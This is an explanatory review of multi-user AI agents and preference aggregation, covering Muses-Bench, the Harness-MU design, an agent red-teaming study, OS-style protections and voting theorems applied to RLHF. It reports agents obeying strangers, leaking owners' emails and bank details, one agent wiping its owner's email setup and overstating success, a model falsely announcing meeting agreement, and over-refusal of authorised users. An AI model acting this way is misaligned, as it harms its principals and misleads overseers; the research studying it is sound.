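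An editor could instead detect conflicting changes and ask the writers to resolve them. Ellis and Gibbs thought involving users this way was often valuable, but they didn't want keeping the copies identical to depend on it, because people make mistakes. Their algorithm keeps the copies identical without anyone's help, and the writers can then correct the text.

Choosing between Monday and Tuesday is aggregation, and the editor has no information about which day would suit Ann and Ben better. Keeping only the later change would produce a readable sentence, but the day would depend on who typed last. Ann and Ben have to talk to each other. Ellis and Gibbs expected this, and noted that users of such systems often had an audio or video link outside the editor.

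## Language-model agents that serve several people

Ann and Ben's editor couldn't choose between Monday and Tuesday because it received only letters and their positions. If they asked a shared assistant to arrange the meeting, it could also read that Ann will be travelling on Tuesday and that Ben would just prefer not to come in on Monday. But developers have trained language models mostly on conversations with one person at a time.

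The usual chat format has a single user slot for both people's messages, so the model can tell them apart only by the names in the text. Those names aren't protected as the sender's number is in Lampson's message system. Some formats have an extra role for the application's developer, but this doesn't help the model tell one user from another.

Yang and colleagues describe an alternative in which each person has a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested offered separate roles. They tried three ways of labelling messages within the single slot, and their access-control results hardly changed. These results don't show whether separate roles would help, because a model would need training to use them.

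### Three office tasks

Yang and colleagues' set of tests, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models in its latest version. It has three tasks, all set in an imaginary company.

In the instruction task, employees of different ranks send requests at the same time. For example, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new product, while an engineer wants to continue it and write about it on a personal blog. The prompt states that the higher rank wins when requests conflict, so this is arbitration. One score, called F₁, measures whether the model accepts the right instructions:

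F₁ = 2 × (instructions rightly accepted) / (instructions accepted + instructions it should have accepted)

If a model accepts four instructions, and three are among the five it should have accepted, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67. A second score measures how well the model carries out instructions, using requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

The access-control task tests isolation. The model holds a secret, such as salary data, and a list of the people who may see it. *Privacy* is the share of unauthorised people who don't get the secret, and *utility* is the share of authorised people who do. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility. In most of the scenarios, unauthorised users try to persuade the model to make an exception.

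In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that every required attendee can make. In half of the 216 scenarios, everyone gives their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask for some of it. The task resembles aggregation because the model picks one time for the whole group. But the scoring treats each required attendee's availability as a fixed limit, so the model never has to decide whose wishes to override.

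These are the scores, out of 100, for four of the strongest models and the weakest:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
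| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has the best average and arranges the most meetings, but it still fails to arrange one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reveals a secret to the wrong person, but it withholds the secret from about 40 percent of the people who should have it.

Nearly every model scores lower on carrying out instructions when users' requests conflict than when they are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls from 94.2 to 86.8, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2. Several models also protect private information less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Meetings become harder to arrange as the group grows. In one transcript, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required attendee had just said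 he couldn't make it.

Yang and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, and another language model plays the users in the conversations. To check that the cases were realistic, they asked people to rate 60 of them from the access-control and meeting tasks. About 81 percent of the plausibility ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is some evidence that the scenarios are realistic, but it doesn't show how often the same failures would happen in a real office.

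### The same tasks with one person speaking

A model might fail to schedule a meeting for six people because scheduling is hard, even if only one person is asking. Yang and colleagues therefore reran the tasks on four older models, changing the number of people who spoke and keeping as much else as possible the same. In the meeting task, a single organiser answered for everyone from their calendars. In the access-control task, one person spoke to the model without the others present. Each cell gives the score with several people speaking, then with one:

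| Model | Meetings, availability given at the start | Meetings, some availability withheld | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 → 89.7 | 59.3 → 86.1 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 94.4 | 56.5 → 77.8 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 → 76.9 | 50.9 → 80.6 | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 68.9 → 90.3 | 70.7 → 85.9 | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 |

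The meeting results are the best evidence in Muses-Bench that serving several people is difficult in itself. With the same attendees and constraints, every model scored 15 to 32 points higher when it dealt with a single organiser. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of each person separately.

Some of the gain may come from fewer simulation errors. When several people speak, a language model has to simulate all of them, and it can make mistakes. When Yang and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three models they checked. An organiser who reads from calendars leaves less room for such mistakes.

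The organiser also resembles an added layer. They collect everyone's constraints and pass them to the model, which then serves one person, as it was trained to do. A calendar program could do much of the collecting.

In the privacy tests, three of the four models protected secrets better when they dealt with several people than with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. GPT-5.2 changed most. With several people, it revealed nothing to unauthorised users but refused many authorised ones. With one person, it served nearly every authorised user but leaked the secret in about a third of the cases. Having other people present seems to have made it more cautious with everyone, but no better at distinguishing authorised users from unauthorised ones.

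When users' instructions didn't conflict, all four models scored 2 to 6 points lower with only one user's request, a difference that could be due to chance. When instructions did conflict, presenting each top-ranked user's request alone raised Qwen3 30B's score by 11 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 6. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7. Adding a second user does make models worse at arranging meetings, but following compatible instructions from several people seems no harder than following one person's.

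Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a verified list of users and their ranks to the prompt, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3 30B improved by about 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 6 points worse, while the changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. The team then tried removing requests from everyone below the top rank before the model saw them. This raised GPT-4o mini's score by 15 points but seemed to lower Qwen3 30B's, perhaps because the lower-ranked requests contained context that the model needed.

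### A separate worker for each user

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the rules in the harness, the ordinary software around it. It gives each user a separate *worker*, a call to the model that deals only with that user. This is much like IBM's control program, which ran a one-user system for each person.

Suppose Ann may see the salary budget and Ben may not, and both ask for it.

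1. A program called the gatekeeper looks up the permissions and records that Ann is authorised and Ben isn't. It uses no language model, so nobody can talk it into a different answer.
2. The mediator, a call to the language model, drafts guidance for each worker. It tells Ann's worker to share the budget, and Ben's to refuse politely and offer other help. It receives the permissions from the gatekeeper and has instructions not to change them.
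3. Ann's worker replies to Ann, and Ben's to Ben. Neither worker receives the other person's conversation, so Ben can't influence what Ann's worker writes.
4. Before Ben receives his reply, a program searches it for the secret text. If it finds any, it replaces the reply with a standard refusal.

In the instruction task, this last program checks whether the reply meets requirements such as a fixed closing phrase, and sends it back for revision if it doesn't.

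Fan and colleagues tested the system on the instruction and access-control tasks from Muses-Bench with four models. On access control, they compared it with a single agent that dealt with everyone:

| Model | Privacy, single agent | Privacy, workers before the final check | Utility, single agent | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
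| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

Every model scored 100 for privacy after the final check, because the check had already removed any text that the score would count as a leak. A reply that conveyed the secret in other words could pass both, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that matching text is a weak defence against disguised leaks.

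The column for the workers before the check is more informative, because it shows that separate workers leaked about as often as the single agent did. Ben's worker presumably had the secret in its prompt, since it couldn't have revealed the secret otherwise. Fan and colleagues mention that the workers' prompts repeat some of the information about the protected resource. IBM's control program was stricter, since Ben's virtual machine had no address for Ann's memory.

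The gains in utility are better supported. Authorised users got the secret much more often from their own workers, and the final check never wrongly blocked an authorised user. In Yang and colleagues' controls, all four models also served authorised users better when nobody else was in the conversation.

Harness-MU also improved instruction following. GPT-4.1 nano improved most, from 42 to 91 percent of requirements met when users agreed, and from 31 to 78 percent when they conflicted. Revision explains only part of this gain, because the model already met 83 and 72 percent, respectively, before any corrections. The separate workers may not explain the rest, since isolating a user with compatible instructions helped no model in Yang and colleagues' controls. The written guidance Harness-MU gives each worker may matter more.

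The system costs more to run. In the access-control tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it made about 51 model calls per scenario instead of 6 and used five times as much text. It was still slightly faster because the workers ran in parallel.

Harness-MU is good evidence that an added layer can handle isolation and arbitration if someone has already specified the rules. It needs a list of secrets, a list of who may see each one, and a rank for every user. In a real team, people delegate informally, and nobody has listed everything that is confidential. Lower-ranked users also get little when requests conflict. The system's score, averaged over everyone involved, was only 14 to 18 percent, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the need to reject many lower-ranked users' requests.

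They didn't test the meeting task, where several speakers caused the most trouble. Separate workers wouldn't be enough for it, because Ann's and Ben's workers would still have to agree on one time. People using IBM's virtual machines had a similar problem when two users wanted to change the same file.

### Agents with one owner

Many agents belong to one person but communicate with others. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six such agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each had an owner, an email account, a long-term memory and its own virtual computer, where it could run almost any command. The owners and other researchers talked to the agents by email and on a chat server.

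The agents had a record of who their owner was, but they carried out most requests from other people if the requests didn't look harmful. They ran commands and moved files for people who had no connection with the owner. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine. Another disclosed bank details from its owner's email.

In another case, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so after the researcher approved a more drastic step, it wiped the owner's email setup on the agent's computer and reported success. The owner couldn't use the account through the agent until he reinstalled the software, but the email was still on the provider's server.

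These failures resemble the one in Tymshare's compiler, which used the company's authority to do what a user had asked. The compiler followed the same rule every time, but two agents running on the same language model responded differently to the same request from the same researcher. One refused and the other complied. They later discussed the request in a shared channel and agreed on the more cautious policy.

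Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not measure how often they happen. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more access than a careful company would give them. The agents also resisted several attempts at manipulation. But the problems arose even though each agent had only one principal. The agents couldn't be relied on for isolation or for a simple kind of arbitration, in which the owner's interests should come before a stranger's.

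Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from those that may need a different architecture. In the second group, they include agents' inability to reliably tell instructions from data, because a language model receives both as text. In their view, checking people's identities wouldn't remove this problem. Even if they are right, software around the model can still limit the damage, for example by preventing the agent from sending the owner's email to strangers even when it misunderstands a message.

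### Operating-system protections that agents lack

Comparing agents with operating systems suggests which limits to build. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and checks today's agents for each one. The title refers to ring 0, where the core of the Multics supervisor ran. By default, an agent acts with all the authority of the person whose computer it uses, even when it is responding to text in a downloaded file.

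| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched | Works in essentially the same way | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that doesn't cover every route | 26 |
| Changed | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |

Most of the mechanisms that agents lack are protections. Agents can manage files and run several tasks at once, as an operating system can, but they generally lack internal limits on resources, separate levels of privilege, and a log that the agent can't alter. Of the 11 mechanisms that fully match those in an operating system, only four are protections, and all four are at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

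This count is a rough guide because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. Li and colleagues based 84 of the verdicts on their own analysis of designs and documentation. They also tested 25 mechanisms on three coding agents, which confirmed 16 verdicts, made 7 more precise and changed 2 from "missing" to "degraded". All of this work concerns agents that serve one user, so it shows what a shared agent would lack but not what happens when people share one.

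Li and colleagues also applied Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to existing defences. Rules in a prompt fail all three requirements because the model may not follow them, other text in the prompt can override them, and nobody can verify in advance what the model will do. Checks outside the model can meet the requirements, but only if they cover every route to a resource. In the coding agents, a check in one tool sometimes did not stop another tool from reaching the same file. Harness-MU keeps its permissions outside the model, which is consistent with Anderson's requirements, but its search for secret text covers only one way to reveal a secret.

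One popular response is to run an existing agent unchanged inside a secure environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* calls such products wrappers and explains that adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. A wrapper can protect a computer from the agent. But everything inside the wrapper still goes into one context, so if Ann and Ben share an agent, the wrapper won't protect Ann's information from Ben.

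### Where the rules come from

None of these studies tests aggregation. Muses-Bench and Harness-MU both fix ranks and permissions in advance, and each agent in the two-week experiment had one owner. The meeting task in Muses-Bench comes closest, because a secondary score adds up how well the chosen time suits everyone. But Yang and colleagues decided to count everyone equally, so the model only has to find a good time under that rule.

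They think that outside the benchmark, authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent rather than from seniority, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision. They also checked whether models were influenced by job titles when the prompt assigned authority on a different basis. In one test, the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, often an intern, and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 7 points, so the titles seem to have influenced it despite the explanation.

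Suppose Ann and Ben have equal rank and no free time in common, and nobody has told the assistant how to choose between them. If it picks a day, it has weighed their wishes, even if no one chose the weights. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model without a rule may favour whoever writes more assertively. Shapira and colleagues saw that their agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently or pressed hardest.

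## Training an AI on the preferences of several people

Developers can fix an assistant's ranks and weights beforehand, as Yang and colleagues did in their office tests. In training, developers usually combine many people's judgements without writing down any weights, so the method they use determines the weights.

### One reward from many raters

Developers who use RLHF usually start with a language model they have already trained to imitate good answers. They fit a second model, the *reward model*, to people's comparisons. They then train the language model on the rewards this second model gives, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from the model they started with.

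To turn choices into numbers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it gets closer to 100 percent as A's lead grows. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the chance the same. The fitting program searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

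This is a reasonable model of one person who makes more mistakes when two answers are close. But suppose the raters disagree, and each always picks the answer they value more:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 3 | B |
| Average value | 0.6 | 1.2 | |

The labels favour A by 60 to 40. The formula gives A a 60 percent chance of being preferred when its reward is 0.41 higher than B's, so the fitted rewards differ by that amount. Training then pushes the language model towards A, although B is worth twice as much on average.

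Now suppose the 40 percent value B at only 0.1. B's average value falls to 0.04, so A is clearly better by that measure. But every rater makes the same choice as before, and the fitted gap is still 0.41. The comparisons don't record how much people care, so a better reward model couldn't recover it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that any method, however many such comparisons it has, will rank the answers differently from their average value for some population.

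They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its raters come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college.

Average value isn't always the right goal either. It gives great influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

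The worked example also depends on raters always choosing the answer they value more. If each person's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the table as rewards, the larger group picks A about 73 percent of the time and the smaller group about 5 percent. A then gets only 46 percent of the choices, and the fitted reward favours B. People who care less make more mistakes, so we can partly infer how much they care from how often they make them. But if everyone is twice as sensitive to the same differences, A gets 53 percent of the choices and the fitted reward favours A again.

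Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value a method can lose when raters are noisy in this way. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how closely choices follow values. If each person makes one comparison, then for every method there is a case in which the best possible average is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

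times what the method achieves. When β is 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 percent of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that if raters compare pairs chosen at random and there are enough comparisons, the fitted reward ranks the answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

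With two answers, this is simply a majority vote. With three, it can be something else. Suppose developers add a poor answer, C. The 60 percent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now wins, though most raters still think A is the best answer and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

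The raters who like A can reverse this result by lying. If more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls below 60 percent and A wins. Developers who pool comparisons are therefore running an election in which some voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Learning people's aims from their behaviour

A machine could also learn what people want by watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an *assistance game*, played by a person and a robot. Only the person knows how much each outcome is worth to them, but that worth is the reward for both players. Both therefore gain when the robot learns what the person wants, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

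In one of their examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to Ann and a staple 0.52. She would get the most from her own work, 1.04, by making two staples. But the robot would conclude that she strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, and the robot can infer that she values the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

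Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the game to a group with competing aims. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a robot that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. Because the people now want different things from the robot, each may get a better result by misleading it about their preferences.

Suppose Ben shares the supplies, values a paperclip at 0.1 and a staple at 0.9, and makes two staples. The robot takes two items of one kind as a sign of a strong preference, about 0.78 to 0.22, and one of each as a sign of indifference:

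| What Ann makes | What the robot makes | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 90 staples | 46.8 | 81 | 127.8 |
| Two paperclips | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ann slightly prefers staples, but she does better by making paperclips. Her gain costs Ben much more than it gives her.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulation where two people moved around a small grid and a robot learned from their combined routes. The second person did best by taking the route they really preferred when the two had similar tastes, but a misleading route worked better when their tastes were very different. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration for a common type of learning method. They compare the problem to Microsoft's chatbot Tay,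 which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist remarks within a day, after pranksters fed it extreme messages.

They also found that honesty is always people's best choice if they care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, compared with what the robot does later. A smaller stake in those results also helps, though their two papers give different figures for how much. In the office-supplies example, Ann loses only 0.04 by making two paperclips instead of one of each, which is too little to stop her. Someone who compares chatbot answers for a living usually has no stake in the comparison itself, so this remedy offers little help with RLHF.

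### What Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Changing the voting rule can't remove all of these problems. In 1785 Condorcet noticed that majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no best answer.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. It asks for four things:

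- The rule accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a complete group ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. The Borda count breaks the third, which is why adding C could change the winner from A to B. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging people's values, because averaging uses more than rankings. But averaging needs a common scale on which 3 for Ben means three times as much as 1 for Ann, and rankings can't provide one.

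The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings, accept every combination of rankings, and allow at least three options to win. Such a rule must be a dictatorship if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options. Gibbard later proved a similar theorem for rules that involve chance, and Fickinger and colleagues applied both theorems to assistance games in which demonstrations carry little weight.

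*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with *k* raters, any RLHF method that never rewards lying can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total value. The paper also studies a method that does reward lying, in which a single rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that mattered to nobody.

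These theorems show that trouble must arise for some combinations of preferences, but not for all. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that AI systems follow the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. If everyone ranks A above B and C but people disagree about the order of B and C, a system can still learn to choose A. Where there is no such agreement, Korinek and Balwit leave the decision to governance, and they expect larger groups to agree on less.

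### Repairs to the training method

Researchers have proposed several ways to train on conflicting preferences:

| Repair | Kind | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range of rewards for each answer | Patch | The reward model's output | The comparisons and training on one number |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Added layer | Several reward models, and a rule that favours the worst-off group | The comparisons and the way developers fit each reward |
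| Personalised models | Added layer | A separate reward or model for each user | Training for each user |
| Median of individual rewards | Added layer | A rule that combines the raters' rewards, and a record of who made each comparison | The way developers fit each reward |
| Nash learning | Redesign | Win rates between answers replace the single reward | The comparisons |

The patch comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible values, which is wider where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

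| Training data and reward | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range nearly halved the failures, with a small loss in helpfulness. But the raters disagreed because they were given different instructions, not because they came from groups with different values. The experiment also scored the reward models but didn't train a chatbot on them.

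In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied groups of raters who want different things. In their data, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training a language model on a single reward made its reviews very positive but did nothing to shorten them. Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward for each group, and trains the model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. The researchers report that it outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small models by current standards.

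In the worked example, MaxMin with the true values would give answer B a quarter of the time, and each group would get 0.75 on average. But comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards, so the same comparisons would result if the larger group valued A at 11 and B at 10. The smaller group would then always be worse off, so MaxMin would always choose B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) avoids this ambiguity. Someone who uses MaxMin therefore has to decide where zero is for each group. MaxMin also takes a lot of computation and can make training unstable, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative.

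Personalised models avoid combining preferences, much as IBM gave every user a virtual machine. They depend on a reward model that can learn what one person likes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user, and reports that the best current reward models "struggle significantly". Even if reward models improve, a shared model may be preferable when a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out. Some decisions also need a single answer for everyone involved, such as the date of a meeting between Ann and Ben.

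Other repairs use an explicit voting rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward formula for each rater, then take the median across raters of each number in the formula. A simpler vote shows why a median discourages exaggeration. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the developer uses the average, the third person can ask for 1,500 words and get exactly 600. The median stays at 200 words however much the third person exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method leaves little incentive to lie when there are enough comparisons, but only under assumptions such as being able to vary each feature of the answers independently. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison, so developers can't use old data if they have discarded that record.

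*Nash learning* replaces the single reward with how often raters prefer one answer to another, and finds a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that for large β its worst-case loss is about β/2, the best any method can guarantee. RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice as large even without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially with β. This is good evidence that a redesign can help, but only in the worst case. In the example with three answers, Nash learning always chooses A, because 60 percent prefer it to each of the others. The Borda count chooses B, which has the highest average value if the values of A and B are as before and both groups value C below B.

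Much of the existing work carries over to all these methods. Developers can fit a reward for one person, or for a group that agrees, as they do now. They can also train a model to maximise a score without knowing how many people's wishes went into it. A deception check that compares a model's account of its actions with a log works the same way for one user or fifty. A shared assistant may have good reason to keep Ann's salary from Ben, so the check would need a small addition to allow the assistant to withhold the information but not to lie about it.

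### The alignment trilemma

In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim a more general limit, which they call the alignment trilemma. They say that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and keep its use of resources manageable (no more than polynomial in the size of the problem).

Their definition of representing people is much weaker than this suggests. A *policy* π, meaning a way of choosing answers, is representative to within ε if

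| average of V_h(π) over all people h − V̂(π) | ≤ ε

Here V_h(π) is the policy's value to person h, and V̂(π) is the system's estimate of the average. The condition limits the error in the estimate but does not constrain the policy. In the worked example, a model that always gives answer A has an average value of 0.6. If the system's estimate is also 0.6, the model counts as perfectly representative, even though 40 percent of people get nothing they value. A model that was useless to everybody would also meet the condition if the system estimated its value at zero.

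The average value of one policy can also be estimated from a relatively small sample. If people could rate the policy on a common scale from 0 to 1, then by a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 people chosen at random would be enough to get within 0.01 of the true average with 95 percent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, put the number of samples needed for global representation at 10 million to 100 million. Comparisons can't supply such ratings, but that is a limit more computing power wouldn't remove.

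The paper's main bound grows with 2^d, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the context. Exponential growth of this kind can occur with only one user. Fifty yes-or-no features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and if Ann's preferences followed no pattern across them, a system would have to ask her about each combination. The bound also has *n* in the denominator, so if *n* is the number of people, as it is later in the paper, the bound gets weaker as the population grows.

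Sahoo and colleagues give an informal statement and a sketch of each trade-off, but no full proof. They acknowledge that they haven't tested where current systems fall. Some of the tensions they describe may be real. For example, collecting feedback from more kinds of people may make it easier for someone to slip in false data. But their argument doesn't establish a limit on representing diverse values.

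A condition about diversity would have to limit how much each group loses. Chakraborty and colleagues measure this loss as the gap between how well a group would do with a model trained just for it and how well it does with the shared model. They prove a lower bound on the gap that is higher for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. In the worked example, if the model always gives A, the larger group loses nothing and the smaller group loses 3. If it always gives B, the larger group loses 1 and the smaller group loses nothing. No mixture of the two answers reduces both losses to zero, and more computing power would not change that.

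### How these limits differ from CAP

The theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite resemble the CAP theorem, which showed that replicas can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a network partition. Each theorem proves that no design can meet all of a set of reasonable demands, so designers have to choose which demand to relax. When combining people's preferences, they might let an extra answer change the winner, restrict the preferences that people can express, or accept that people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying.

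But the computers in London and Paris have no stake in who gets the microscope, and they can disagree only because messages don't get through. Once the link works again, they can exchange the missed messages and settle on one record. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, assumes that everyone's ranking has already arrived complete and correct. Ann and Ben can still want different outcomes even if they know everything about each other's wishes.

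Dishonest raters are also a different problem from faulty nodes. Loyal generals can outvote a traitor and ignore what he wanted, because they only need to agree on an order. A rater who exaggerates is still one of the people the system should serve, so developers can't simply discard that rater's preferences.

Relaxing a demand also has different consequences in the two fields. A bank that lets its cash machines work without a connection accepts a small risk of overdrafts and can recover some of the cost through fees. A developer who chooses a rule for combining preferences decides how often each group gets the answer it prefers. In the worked example, majority rule always gives the 60 percent their answer, and maximising average value always gives the 40 percent theirs. MaxMin divides the answers between them in a proportion that depends on where the developer sets zero.
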